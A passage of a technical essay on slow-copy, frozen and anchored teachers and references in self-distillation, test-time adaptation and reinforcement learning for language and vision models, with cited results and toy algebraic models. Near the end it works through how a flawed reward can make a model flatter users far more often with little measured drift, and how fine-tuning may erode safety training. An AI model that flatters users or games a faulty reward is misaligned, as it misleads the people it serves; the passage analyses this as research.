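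Bad labels can also do harm before a teacher has drifted far. Hoang and colleagues tested CoTTA with pictures of the same class arriving together, and measured an error rate of 98.6% on its first pass through ImageNet-C. At τ = 0.001, the original weights would still have made up 31% of the teacher at the end of that pass. With the classes mixed, Sójka and colleagues measured an error rate of 63.2%. Batches dominated by a few classes distort the normalization statistics, which directly worsens the predictions and also the labels used for further training.

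Changing the learning rate does not separate the causes, because a lower rate both slows the student's drift and reduces the harm from each wrong label. Sójka and colleagues used the true labels to choose the best learning rate for each benchmark. This raised the accuracy of AdaContrast with a slow teacher from 18.8% to 36.1% on repeated ImageNet-C. It also raised CoTTA's average accuracy over four benchmarks from 51.2% to 59.5%, higher than the 53.1% CoTTA reached with a frozen teacher and the best rate for that setup. A deployed system has no true labels for choosing the rate.

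Two further experiments could separate the effect of bad labels from the effect of the teacher's movement. One would keep the teacher frozen but corrupt its labels at the same rate that a slow teacher's labels got worse in an earlier run. If the student still collapsed, bad labels would be enough to cause collapse even when the teacher doesn't move. The other would let a slow teacher follow a student that trains on correct labels, and check whether the teacher's predictions got worse as it moved away from its starting point.

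## When does a copy that follows do better than one that stays put?

A slowly updated copy does better than a frozen one when something outside the two networks keeps correcting the live network. The slow copy then follows a network that is improving, while the frozen one keeps producing an untrained model's targets. The classifiers that collapsed in long tests had no such correction. Language models get this correction when they train on programs that either run or fail, or on questions with known answers. There, slow copies have usually matched or beaten frozen ones, though some of the gains were very small.

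### How a model can teach itself

A language model can act as its own teacher because the same weights give different probabilities under different prompts. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use this for problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes an answer, and the training program runs it and collects feedback, such as an error message. The program then adds to the prompt the feedback, a correct solution if the model found one in another attempt, or both. It recalculates the probability of each token of the original answer under this longer prompt. The model with the original prompt is the student, and the model with the longer prompt is the teacher. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

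In one example, the task was to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was that n should be left out. With that feedback in the prompt, the model gave lower probabilities to the few tokens that made the range include n and almost the same probabilities to the others. Training therefore mainly corrects the faulty part of the answer.

The usual alternative is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. It gives every token in an answer the same credit or blame. On 131 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after teaching itself.

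*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* gives the teacher an expert's worked answer to the same question instead of error messages. On a test of choosing the right call to a software tool, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% with one. The teacher also stayed fairly close to the original model, at a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to imitate the demonstrations directly.

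In both methods the new information reaches the teacher through its prompt. That leaves open which weights the teacher should have.

### Current, frozen and slow teachers

Hübotter and colleagues compared four teachers on the programming problems. The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent over the first 90 training steps, with standard errors from three runs.

| Teacher | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
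|---|---|---|
| Current student | 36.1 ± 1.6 | 29.8 ± 1.3 |
| Frozen | 48.8 ± 0.7 | 44.4 ± 0.2 |
| Slow copy, τ = 0.01 | 49.3 ± 0.3 | 45.3 ± 0.2 |
| Current teacher mixed with the initial one | 50.6 ± 0.9 | 45.6 ± 0.2 |

The current student was a bad teacher, and training with it eventually diverged. The other three teachers gave similar results. The student's best accuracy was half a point higher with the slow copy than with the frozen teacher, which is within the margin of error. Its average accuracy was 0.9 points higher, about three standard errors, so it probably did learn a little faster from the slow copy. Hübotter and colleagues call updating the teacher a critical component of their method, but their results better support their other remark, that the method performs well with a frozen teacher.

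The test was also too short to show unlimited drift or most of the benefit of following, because the starting weights still made up 40% of the slow copy after 90 steps at τ = 0.01.

The frozen teacher probably did so well because only its weights were frozen. Its prompt kept changing, since the feedback always concerned the student's latest answers and the sample solutions came from a student that was solving more problems. Before training, the model solved 42.5% of the problems when its prompt contained the program's output and one of its own correct solutions. A student trained with the frozen teacher reached 48.8%, so the initial teacher's accuracy did not limit the student's.

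*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* found that a frozen teacher was stable but consistently worse than the slow copy, and some of its runs were much longer relative to the half-life. The medical training set has about 20,000 questions and the batches held at most 64, so one pass takes at least 312 steps. The lowest update rate tried was 0.01, so after one pass the starting weights made up at most about 4% of the teacher. After a second pass, which was typical for tasks of this kind, they made up at most 0.2%.

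Although the teacher had moved almost entirely away from its starting weights, the model kept its old abilities. Its accuracy on medical questions rose from 30.1% to 40.2%, while its average on six older benchmarks went from 65.5% to 65.4%. Training the model to imitate the demonstrations directly raised its medical accuracy to 35.5% and lowered the older average to 60.2%. In another experiment, the model learned three skills one after another and kept the earlier ones. A teacher frozen before this training would never have gained the first skill, and could have pulled the model back toward its old behavior wherever the tasks overlapped.

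In a less successful replication, *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The teacher's extra information was a successful attempt at the same question. When the teacher had the student's current weights, accuracy stayed near zero for much of training, and the model fell back on stock patterns of reasoning and searching that had little to do with the question.

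Both a frozen teacher and a slow copy prevented this. Performance dipped and then recovered with either teacher, but it recovered faster and ended higher with the slow copy. The update rate was 0.05 and the run lasted 200 steps, which is about 15 half-lives, so less than 0.004% of the slow copy still came from its starting weights. This is better evidence for following than the 90-step comparison, because here the copy had moved away from its starting point. However, even with the slow copy, the model's average score over seven sets of questions rose only from 11.4% to 20.6%, while GRPO reached 34.8%.

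The outside information can be a more detailed prompt instead of a checked answer. In *PE-OPSD*, the teacher sees a longer description of the picture to be generated, written by another model, while the student sees only the short prompt. Such descriptions raised the untrained generator's score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts, from 0.737 to 0.850, so the student can learn from the difference. The frozen teacher kept up with the slowest copy early in training, then levelled off lower.

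### A reference policy that follows

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the model learns from the reward, and the penalty only keeps it close to the reference policy. A frozen reference can then hinder learning, because the penalty applies to improvements as well as to any other change from the original model.

Zhang and Ba used a slow copy as the reference when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with known answers. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, was 50.8% with ordinary GRPO and 53.9% with their method. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 50.3% to 52.8%. Their method also did better when the model had 16 attempts at each problem, so the gain did not come from the model concentrating on a few answers it already preferred.

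It is hard to tell from these results how much the slow copy contributed, because Zhang and Ba also changed how they estimate the KL divergence. An exact calculation covers every token in the vocabulary, often well over 100,000, at each position in the answer. To save memory, programs commonly estimate the divergence from only the token the model produced. Zhang and Ba's "top-k" estimator calculates the contribution of the most probable tokens exactly (32 in the recommended setting) and samples one token to represent the rest. In the abstract, they attribute the OlympiadBench gain to both changes together, but in their discussion of the results they attribute it to the slow copy.

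Their experiments on answering questions with a search engine separate the two changes. The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of questions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.2% |
| GRPO with a slow copy as reference | 34.8% |
| The same, with top-k estimation of KL(live ‖ copy) | 36.4% |
| The same, with top-k estimation of KL(copy ‖ live) | 42.3% |

The slow copy accounts for 3.6 of the 11.1 points gained between the first and last rows. The new estimator and the change in the direction of the divergence together account for the other 7.5. These figures do not give the estimator's effect with a fixed reference, but Zhang and Ba report that a slow copy also beat a fixed reference when the estimator was used.

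A gain of 3.6 points is not large for this kind of training. Yang and colleagues ran plain GRPO with the same base model, training questions and seven tests, and reached 34.8%, the same score Zhang and Ba obtained with the slow copy. The two groups used different settings, so this does not invalidate the improvement Zhang and Ba measured within their own set-up. But ordinary differences between two implementations of GRPO can evidently affect the score as much as the choice of reference does.

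The idea dates from 2024, when two methods for training language models on human preferences, TR-DPO and WARP, used moving references. But a moving reference evidently doesn't make up for a penalty that suits the task badly. In Zhang and Ba's search experiments, WARP reached only 10.6%, far below GRPO. They attribute this to WARP calculating one penalty for the whole answer, so that training penalizes each token for the differences at all later positions as well as its own. Their own method penalizes each token only for the difference at its position, which they found works better for long chains of reasoning.

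Zhang and Ba needed some penalty, because training all the weights without one led to collapse. They set its coefficient to only 0.001, and their copy's half-life was about 690 iterations. A reference like this restrains sudden changes but lets the model eventually move far from where it started.

Letting the reference follow the model is sensible when the reward is hard to cheat, as when a mathematics answer is checked against the correct one. When the reward is another model's estimate of what people would prefer, the reference also has to keep the model away from worthless text that scores well, and a slow copy would drift towards such text along with the model. The results from mathematics and search are therefore weak evidence about whether a following reference is safe in preference training.

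### How much correction is enough?

A model with a single number shows when following pays. Let the number be a network's error, its distance from the behaviour one wants. Suppose that feedback in the prompt removes a share c of the teacher's error, but that the teacher's targets also contain a fixed error d which the feedback does not touch. If the teacher's own error is e, a student that trains until it settles ends up with an error of

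(1 − c)e + d.

If the teacher is frozen, its error e stays at its initial value, and the student stops improving once it has learned what it can from that teacher. A slowly updated copy absorbs the student's improvement and then gives the student a better target. Both keep changing until e = (1 − c)e + d, which gives an error of d/c.

Take an initial error of 10 and d = 0.6.

| Share of the error removed, c | Student's final error, frozen teacher | Student's final error, slow copy |
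|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 6 |
| 0.06 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 10.3 | 20 |
| 0 | 10.6 | grows without limit |

The slow copy does better than a frozen teacher when c × 10 is greater than d, which is also the condition for the first round of teaching to improve the student. A copy that follows the student repeats the effect of that first round, whether it helps or harms, while a frozen teacher has that effect only once. When c = 0, the system gets no outside correction, much like a classifier that adapts to unlabelled pictures.

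A 90-step run would show only part of this. In the earlier notation for feedback loops, κ is 1 − c. With c = 0.3 and τ = 0.01, the distance to the resting point halves every 231 steps. After 90 steps, the student's error would be about 6.3 with the slow copy and 7.6 with the frozen teacher, a gap of about a quarter of the eventual advantage. With c = 0.03, the same run would show less than 3% of the eventual damage. Weak correction makes following harmful, but the harm appears slowly, so a short test is more likely to reveal the benefits of following than the dangers.

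In real training c varies, and it depends partly on how well the model can use its prompt. Hübotter and colleagues found that self-teaching improved on GRPO by more in larger models, but did worse than GRPO in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* found a similar pattern on science questions. Self-teaching was worse than direct imitation of the demonstrations with 3 billion parameters, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion.

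Following can therefore work even in a long run. A short run limits the damage when correction is weak, but the search agents and the medical model did well with teachers that had kept almost nothing of their starting weights.

### Errors that teacher and student share

Averaging cannot remove the fixed error d. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *I-SDPO*, make this objection to slow teachers in self-distillation. Their own teacher is a slow copy that is given the correct solution, with τ = 0.05 and a half-life of 13.5 updates. It may still favour one style of solution when several are acceptable, and it has to continue from what the student has written so far, including any mistakes. It also inherits the student's systematic errors. They argue that averaging smooths and delays these errors but "cannot create independent knowledge or correct shared error".

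Other experiments show some errors of this kind. Hübotter and colleagues tried adding the student's own failed program to the teacher's prompt, next to the program's output and a correct solution. The untrained teacher's new program then gave the same output as the failed one 30.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% when the prompt left out the failed program. Adding it also lowered the trained student's accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, students sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text, because their teachers had been given one. Ignoring the first few tokens during training suppressed these phrases. Freezing the teacher probably would not have, since the phrases come from the teacher's prompt.

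Zhang and colleagues also calculate what such a bias costs when a reward is present. Suppose the reward is highest at θ*, the teacher pulls towards θ* + b, and the teacher's pull has λ times the weight of the reward. The model then settles at

θ* + λb/(1 + λ),

which is halfway to the teacher's preferred point if the weights are equal. This treats the teacher's preferred point as fixed. If the teacher is instead a slow copy that always recommends a point at distance b from its own weights, the two networks come to rest at θ* + λb. With equal weights, that is twice as far from the best point. The reward still stops the drift, even though the teacher's prompt corrects nothing, but following has made the bias more expensive.

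Their remedy is to use the teacher only when all 16 sampled answers to a question are wrong, because GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from. If at least one answer is right, the model learns from the reward alone. A model that gets 10% of its answers to a question right has an 18.5% chance of failing all 16 times. At 30%, the chance is only 0.3%, so the teacher's influence fades as the model improves.

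On questions from four sciences, average accuracy was 56.7% with GRPO, 65.7% with the slow teacher alone and 70.3% with the combination. These results are consistent with the argument about shared errors but don't isolate their effect, because the combination also uses a reward that the slow teacher alone does not. The errors did not cause a collapse either. On biology, the combination trained for at least 350 updates, or about 26 half-lives, and reached 50.3%. In the same number of passes through the data, the slow teacher alone reached 45.9%, compared with 32.1% for GRPO.

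## What does a pull towards the initial checkpoint add?

A pull towards the initial checkpoint can limit how far a network moves, which a slow copy cannot do by itself, but only if the pull acts on the live network. Both networks then stop at a distance from the checkpoint that does not depend on the update rate. If the pull acts on the copy alone, the copy only moves a smaller fraction of the distance the live network moves. Limiting the live network's movement restricts improvements as much as harmful changes, so it preserves the checkpoint's faults as well as its strengths.

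### Where the pull acts

In the one-parameter penalty model used earlier, a reward pushes the live parameter upwards with strength g, and a penalty of strength b pulls it towards the copy. The checkpoint is at zero, and the learning rate is again 0.01. Without an anchor, both networks keep moving for as long as training lasts.

**A pull on the copy, with the live network free.** Remove the penalty, so that the live network ignores the copy, and let the copy also return a fraction ρ of the way to zero at each step:

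s ← s + τ(θ − s) − ρs.

If the live parameter stops somewhere, the copy comes to rest where the two terms balance, at

s = τθ/(τ + ρ).

With τ = ρ = 0.001, the copy settles half as far from the initial checkpoint as the live parameter does. The pull puts no fixed limit on how far the copy can move, so if the live parameter stops 1,000 away, the copy stops 500 away.

Blending saved weights has the same effect. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) blends the original model's weights with the fine-tuned model's and compares the resulting networks with slow copies. A slow copy that starts from the original weights is already a blend of this kind, but the original's share fades as training continues. Blending the weights afterwards lets you choose that share. Blending the original weights into a finished slow copy sometimes made the model more robust. But if the original's share is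 50%, the blend still moves half as far as the slow copy does.

**A pull on the copy, with the live network tied to it.** Now restore the penalty. The live parameter settles g/b ahead of the copy, so the copy gains τg/b per step and loses ρs to the pull. It stops at

s = (τ/ρ)(g/b).

With g = b = 1 and τ = ρ = 0.001, the copy stops at 1 and the live parameter at 2. This arrangement does have a ceiling, which depends partly on the update rate τ. Making τ ten times smaller lowers the copy's resting point to 0.1. The ceiling exists only because the penalty limits how far the live network can move from the copy.

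**A pull on the live network.** Leave the copy alone and pull the live parameter towards zero with strength c. When both networks are at rest, the copy has caught up and the penalty between them is zero. Only the push and the new pull remain, so g = cθ and both networks stop at

θ = s = g/c.

With g = 1 and c = 0.1, the resting point is 10. Neither τ nor b affects the resting point, but τ affects how long the networks take to reach it. With b = 1, the copy gets halfway there in about 8,300 steps at τ = 0.001 and about 77,000 at τ = 0.0001.

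| Where the pull acts | Copy's resting point, τ = 0.001 | Copy's resting point, τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy (ρ = 0.001), live network free | 50% of the live displacement | 9% of the live displacement |
| Copy (ρ = 0.001), live network tied to it | 1 | 0.1 |
| Live network (c = 0.1) | 10 | 10 |

These ceilings assume a constant push. In a feedback loop that amplifies its own errors, the push grows with the distance from the initial checkpoint, and too weak a pull doesn't limit that distance. A pull on the live network works like the ridge penalty described earlier, so if a full round of training multiplies an error by κ = 1.2, errors shrink only if the pull's strength is above 0.2. A pull on the copy can be far weaker because the copy updates slowly. At τ = 0.001, the error grows by only 0.02% per step, so any ρ above 0.0002 reverses the growth.

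### The same limits for probabilities

Language models usually have their anchor in the penalty on KL divergence. Training then looks for the policy π that maximizes the average reward minus β times KL(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the fixed reference and β is the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires r − β log(π/π₀) to have the same value for every answer, which gives

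π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β).

Suppose the original model gives a bad answer 0.1% of the time, and a faulty reward function scores that answer higher than all others by r = β. The answer's odds grow by a factor of e, so its probability rises to 0.27% and no higher, however long training continues. More generally, if the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(R/β). This limit is the counterpart of the ceiling g/c. It can be too high to matter, since with R = 1 and β = 0.001 the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰.

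Now suppose that after training settles, an engineer makes the result the new reference and trains again. The second round multiplies the first round's probabilities by exp(r/β), and so on. After K rounds the reference is

π₀ · exp(K · r/β).

| Rounds | Probability of the over-rewarded answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 96% |

Ten rounds with penalty strength β bring the model to the same place as one round with strength β/10. The penalty doesn't reflect this total drift because it measures only the distance from the latest reference. In this example, the divergence in any one round never exceeds about 0.12, but the model's final divergence from the original is about 6.4.

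*Scaling Up RL*, described earlier, periodically replaces its reference in this way, and a slow copy does something similar gradually. In practice, a round usually ends before training has settled, so it moves the model less than the formula predicts, and it takes more rounds to move the model as far.

### A teacher mixed with its initial version

For their self-teaching method, Hübotter and colleagues also build an anchored teacher, which mixes probabilities instead of weights. It needs two sets of probabilities for each token, q from the current model and q₀ from the initial model, both with the feedback in the prompt. It combines them as

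q_mix ∝ q₀^(1−α) · q^α,

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In their comparison α was 0.01.

They derive this rule by finding the teacher that gives the most weight to tokens whose probability has risen since the start, subject to a cap on its KL divergence from the initial teacher. The solution, q₀ · exp(α log(q/q₀)), is the formula for a policy with a fixed reference, with log(q/q₀) in place of the reward and 1/α in place of β.

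The initial teacher keeps nearly all its influence on the mixture. With two possible tokens, if the initial teacher gives one of them 0.1% and the current teacher gives it 99%, the mixture gives it 0.11%. By contrast, after 1,000 steps at an update rate of 0.01, the initial model contributes only 0.004% of a slow copy's weights.

On the scale of log-odds, the mixture moves exactly a fraction α of the distance that the current teacher moves, so by itself it has no ceiling. But the student learns from the mixture, and this closes the loop. Suppose the feedback always raises the log-odds of the better token by d. Once the student has moved by x, the current teacher is at x + d and the initial teacher is still at d, so the mixture is at d + αx. The student catches up with it when

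x = d/(1 − α),

or 1.01d for α = 0.01. A frozen teacher would stop the student at d, and α = 0.9 would let it reach 10d. With a slow copy as the teacher, the student would keep moving by about τd per step.

Hübotter and colleagues present the slow copy as a second way to implement the same limit. This was a reasonable description over their 90 training steps, and the mixture scored only slightly higher. Over a longer run, the two methods differ because only the mixture keeps the initial teacher's share constant. Even the mixture does not enforce a fixed cap on the divergence. In the derivation, α follows from the cap, but holding α at 0.01 lets the divergence grow as the current teacher moves away from the initial one.

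The slow copy also takes up memory for a second set of weights. The mixture needs an extra calculation with the initial model at each step, but no extra memory if the program already keeps that model for a KL penalty. Hübotter and colleagues found that the mixture worked less well when the initial model wasn't given the feedback, presumably because it then pulls the teacher back towards the uncorrected answer.

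### Resetting the copy

Elastic Reset, a 2023 method for training language models on rewards, uses periodic resets as its anchor. Each reset replaces the live network with its slow copy, then replaces the copy with the initial model. The live network therefore returns only part of the way to the initial model and keeps some of what it has learned. In the original tests, on translation, film reviews and technical questions, the method reached higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps.

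How much this limits drift depends on the interval between resets. Suppose a live parameter rises by 0.01 per step and its copy has τ = 0.001. With resets every 1,000 steps, the initial value still makes up 37% of the copy at each reset. The value from which the live parameter restarts then approaches 10, so the parameter never gets much beyond 20. With resets every 5,000 steps, the initial value makes up only 0.7% of the copy, and the restarting value approaches a limit near 6,000, which is too high to be of much use. The copy's half-life and the reset interval therefore need to be chosen together. If the live network were instead fully reset to its original weights, only the interval would matter.

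### A pull that strengthens with drift

Belal, Hollard and colleagues (2026), in *DESA-TTA*, apply a pull to the live network in a system that adapts without labels. The network finds objects in pictures, and a slow teacher supplies the boxes and class names from which it learns. After each training step, the program moves the live network's adapted parameters a fraction α of the way back to their original values θ₀:

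θ ← (1 − α)θ + αθ₀, with α = 0.035 × δ²/(δ² + 0.07²).

Here δ, the drift, is the average change in the adapted parameters relative to their original size. At a drift of 2%, the pull removes about 0.3% of the distance to the initial checkpoint per step. It removes 1.75% at a drift of 7% and 3.1% at 20%, and can never remove more than 3.5%. If every training step moved the parameters by 0.6% of their original size in the same direction, the drift would level off at about 19%.

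The method also lowers the teacher's update rate as the teacher moves away from the original model, and raises it when the teacher's detections are numerous and uncertain. The rate never reaches zero, so lowering it slows the teacher but doesn't limit how far it can move.

Belal and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 driving scenes from the BDD100K dataset and on VOC-C, which has 4,952 pictures for each of 15 kinds of image damage. The table gives average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, as a percentage.

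| | BDD100K | VOC-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 22.0 | 34.0 |
| Slow teacher, fixed rate | 20.3 | 39.5 |
| DESA-TTA | 27.8 | 48.5 |

On BDD100K, the ordinary slow teacher left the detector worse than it was before adaptation, as in many of the long tests with classifiers. The anchored version improved on the original model by 5.8 points. The BDD100K results don't separate the effect of the pull from that of the variable update rate, but the VOC-C results do. The detector scored 43.1 on VOC-C with the variable rate alone, 42.2 with the pull alone, and 48.5 with both. The combined gain of 9.0 points is larger than the sum of the separate gains, 6.3, which fits the idea that a gentle pull helps more when the loop is slow.

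The pull did not prevent useful learning. Belal and colleagues set aside some VOC-C pictures and tested adapted detectors on them. Accuracy kept rising as adaptation continued and ended an average of 16.6 points above the original model's.

A stronger or less selective pull did reduce accuracy on short streams. Belal and colleagues also tested streams of 500 to 1,000 paintings, clip-art pictures and comics, where accuracy was best with a maximum pull of 0.025 per step, compared with 0.045 on VOC-C. Adding a pull of constant strength to the variable update rate raised the VOC-C score from 43.1 to 45.8 but lowered the short-stream score from 46.6 to 46.4. An ordinary penalty on the squared distance from the original weights did worse than the constant pull on both, scoring 44.2 on VOC-C and 45.1 on the short streams. A constant pull acts at full strength from the first steps, when the network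 has the most to learn and few errors have accumulated.

These tests are less severe than the longest ones for classifiers. The BDD100K stream is 750 times shorter than a CCC run, and Belal and colleagues restarted from the original model for each dataset and each kind of damage. They also chose the settings using six of the kinds of damage in VOC-C, although on different pictures. The same pull has yet to be tested on millions of pictures of changing kinds.

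### Anchoring one property and freeing the rest

A network can get better at one task and worse at another in the same run, and an anchor on the whole network would then block both changes. Siméoni and colleagues ran into this with DINOv3, an image model that learns from a slow copy of itself. It kept getting more accurate at classifying whole pictures throughout a million steps of training. But its accuracy at segmentation (assigning a category to every part of a picture) declined after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level.

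The decline appeared together with a change in how the model represents small parts of a picture. The model divides a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each. At 200,000 steps, a patch's vector was similar to those of related patches nearby. By 600,000 steps, it was also similar to those of many unrelated patches. The teacher followed this change despite its slow updates, and by the millionth step its patch similarities were clearly worse than at 200,000.

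Siméoni and colleagues later trained smaller models for a million steps with the finished model as a fixed teacher, and saw no such decline. This is suggestive but not decisive, because the problem mainly affects models with more than 300 million parameters, and only one of these models, with 840 million, was clearly above that size.

For the large model, they anchored only the similarities between patches. Let X be the matrix of the live network's patch vectors for a picture, each scaled to length 1, and let X₀ be the same matrix from an early version of the slow teacher. The product XXᵀ, known as the Gram matrix, contains the similarity of every pair of patches. Training adds the penalty

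‖XXᵀ − X₀X₀ᵀ‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of similarities. If two patch vectors at an angle of 60° both turn by 40° in the same direction, their similarity stays at 0.5 and the penalty stays at zero. The vectors can therefore keep changing as long as their relations to one another stay the same.

The penalty took effect only after the millionth step, when the damage was already severe, but segmentation improved noticeably within 10,000 steps. On ADE20k, a standard segmentation test, the score rose from 50.3 to 53.6. It reached 55.7 when the anchor network processed pictures at twice the usual resolution and its output was then reduced to the usual size. Classification accuracy barely changed, from 88.2% to 88.0%.

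The age of the checkpoint mattered less than one might expect. At the higher resolution, checkpoints from steps 100,000 and 200,000 both scored 55.7 on ADE20k. Siméoni and colleagues call a checkpoint from step 1,000,000 detrimental, but it still scored 54.9, far above the 50.3 without an anchor. Most of the gain at high resolution therefore seems to come from the sharper input. The clearest evidence that the early checkpoint helps is the 3.3-point gain at normal resolution.

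The main recipe replaces the anchor with the current slow teacher every 10,000 steps, up to three times. Scores on ADE20k rose after these replacements, probably because the slow teacher had by then recovered its patch similarities while keeping what it had learned since the early checkpoint.

Refreshing the anchor weakens the guarantee, just as replacing a KL reference does. In the penalty model with g = 1 and c = 0.1, a fixed anchor stops the networks at 10. Moving the anchor to where they settle lets them go on to 20. Three replacements allow 40, and endless replacements allow any distance. DINOv3 still has a limit because the replacements end, but the final anchor is a late version of the network. If the slow teacher had been getting worse between replacements, the new anchor would have preserved the damage.

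Even a fixed anchor protects only the property it measures. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used as its anchor either an earlier checkpoint of the same model or a model trained without the objective that predicts hidden patches. It looked at two properties that patch vectors should preserve. Correspondence means that a patch can be matched with the same place in another view of the picture, and appearance means that simple calculations can recover colour and texture from the vector.

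In a medium-sized model, an anchor trained without the patch objective greatly improved correspondence. In a larger one, the same kind of anchor improved appearance in the deeper layers but did not consistently improve correspondence. Weng and colleagues conclude that preserving the relations between patches does not guarantee that both properties improve. Someone who wants to anchor a property therefore has to measure it directly rather than rely on a related one.

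### What an anchor costs and what it misses

The anchor limits useful learning by the same formulas that limit harm. Suppose the reward is highest at 10 and pushes the live parameter with strength 0.1 × (10 − θ). An anchor at zero with c = 0.1 then stops the network at 5, halfway to the best value. With c = 0.01 the network reaches 9.1, but a harmful constant push of 1 could then carry it to 100.

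For a language model with a fixed reference, a correct answer that starts with a probability of 0.1% and receives an extra reward of β also reaches only 0.27%. Reaching 50% takes an extra reward of about 6.9β. The anchor preserves faults in the same way. If the original model makes a certain mistake in 20% of its answers, and the reward for those answers is lower by β, the mistake still appears in 8.4% after training. Ten rounds of training, with the reference replaced after each round, would reduce it to about 0.001%. Whether to replace the reference therefore depends on whether one trusts the reward more than the original model.

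In *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rely on the reward to train language models to use tools such as web search. They replace GRPO's usual pull towards a frozen reference with a comparison between the model being trained, the student, and a teacher, which is the same current model given a successful solution. Training moves the student towards the teacher at some tokens and away from it at others. Average accuracy over ten tests of mathematics and factual reasoning was 54.9%, 58.5% and 60.7% for three models, compared with 50.4%, 51.1% and 56.5% for GRPO.

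So the frozen reference is not necessary for good results on tasks with checkable answers. But the comparison does not show that the reference held GRPO back, because the new method also gives the model much more detailed guidance. In the same tests, the self-teaching method of Hübotter and colleagues scored about one point below GRPO, so a teacher that moves with the student is not enough by itself to beat GRPO.

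A limit on how far the weights move can also allow a large change in behaviour. On VOC-C, DESA-TTA raised detection accuracy by 14.5 points by adapting only about 21,000 normalization parameters. That change was beneficial, but the size of a weight change doesn't show whether it is good or bad. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji and colleagues, 2024) argues that further fine-tuning undermines a model's alignment disproportionately compared with what the model learned in pre-training, potentially by orders of magnitude. If so, a model could lose its safety training while staying close to its checkpoint by most measures. A penalty on changes in the outputs is a more direct safeguard, but it covers only the inputs on which the program calculates it.

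Some reward errors can change a model's behaviour substantially with little divergence from the original. Suppose the original model flatters the user in 20% of its answers, and the reward is mistakenly 2β higher for flattery than for an honest answer. With a fixed reference, flattery rises to 65% of answers, but the divergence is only about 0.47, compared with 6.4 in the earlier example with the rare bad answer. The anchor is much better at keeping rare behaviour rare than at stopping common behaviour from becoming the norm. A penalty strong enough to hold flattery near 20% would also limit any good habit that the original model shows in a fifth of its answers.

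## What does a fixed dataset add that a checkpoint does not?

A fixed dataset can contain correct answers, whereas a checkpoint can only reproduce the answers the network used to give. Training on such data can therefore correct the checkpoint's faults, and the weights can change freely as long as the answers stay correct. However, the dataset has little effect on how the network handles inputs unlike the ones it contains. Engineers can instead keep the examples out of training and use them as a test that each new version of the slow copy must pass, though the test becomes less reliable with repeated use.

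### Labelled examples in the training loss

Mean Teacher (2017) combines a slow copy with fixed data. Training penalises the student for wrong answers on the labelled pictures (the classification loss) and for differing from the slow teacher (the consistency loss). Tarvainen and Valpola raised the weight of the consistency loss gradually over the first 80 passes through the data. They warn that if this weight is too large, the student stops learning from the labels and the system reinforces its own mistakes. In their tests, the weights that worked well spanned only about a factor of ten.

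Even a small set of labels can help a lot. With labels on 500 of 73,257 pictures of house numbers, Mean Teacher had an error rate of 4.18%. Adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures lowered it to 2.46%, about the same as the 2.50% it reached with all 73,257 labelled. The classifiers that collapsed in long tests had no such labels, but Mean Teacher's task was also easier because its labelled and unlabelled pictures were of the same kind.

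The algebra of feedback loops shows what the labels do. Let e be the teacher's error, measured from the answer that the labels give. Suppose that a student trained only on the teacher's targets would settle at an error of κ₀e + 1, where κ₀ is the factor by which a full round multiplies errors and 1 is a new error that every round adds. A labelled term of weight λ pulls the student's error x towards zero, so the student minimizes

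(x − κ₀e − 1)² + λx².

It settles at (κ₀e + 1)/(1 + λ). As with the ridge penalty, κ is now κ₀/(1 + λ), and if this is below 1 the slow copy comes to rest at an error of

1/(1 + λ − κ₀).

| Weight of the labels, λ | Final error, κ₀ = 0.9 | Final error, κ₀ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | grows without limit |
| 0.1 | 5 | grows without limit |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

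In the right-hand column, the growth stops only when the weight on the labels exceeds 0.2. Increasing the weight further moves the resting point closer to the labeled value.

A pull towards saved weights changes κ in the same way as a pull towards the labels, but it draws the system towards the checkpoint, including any error the checkpoint has. If that error is 5 and κ₀ is 0.9, a pull of weight 1 towards the checkpoint leaves the system with an error of about 5.5, compared with 0.91 for the same pull towards the labels. Wrong labels would add error in the same way as a faulty checkpoint.

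In continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, mixing old examples into the new training data is called rehearsal or replay. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) found that making pretraining data as little as 1% of the fine-tuning mixture kept language models from forgetting it. Such a small share is probably enough because the new text comes from outside the model, so the model does not train on its own errors.

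### Models trained on their own output

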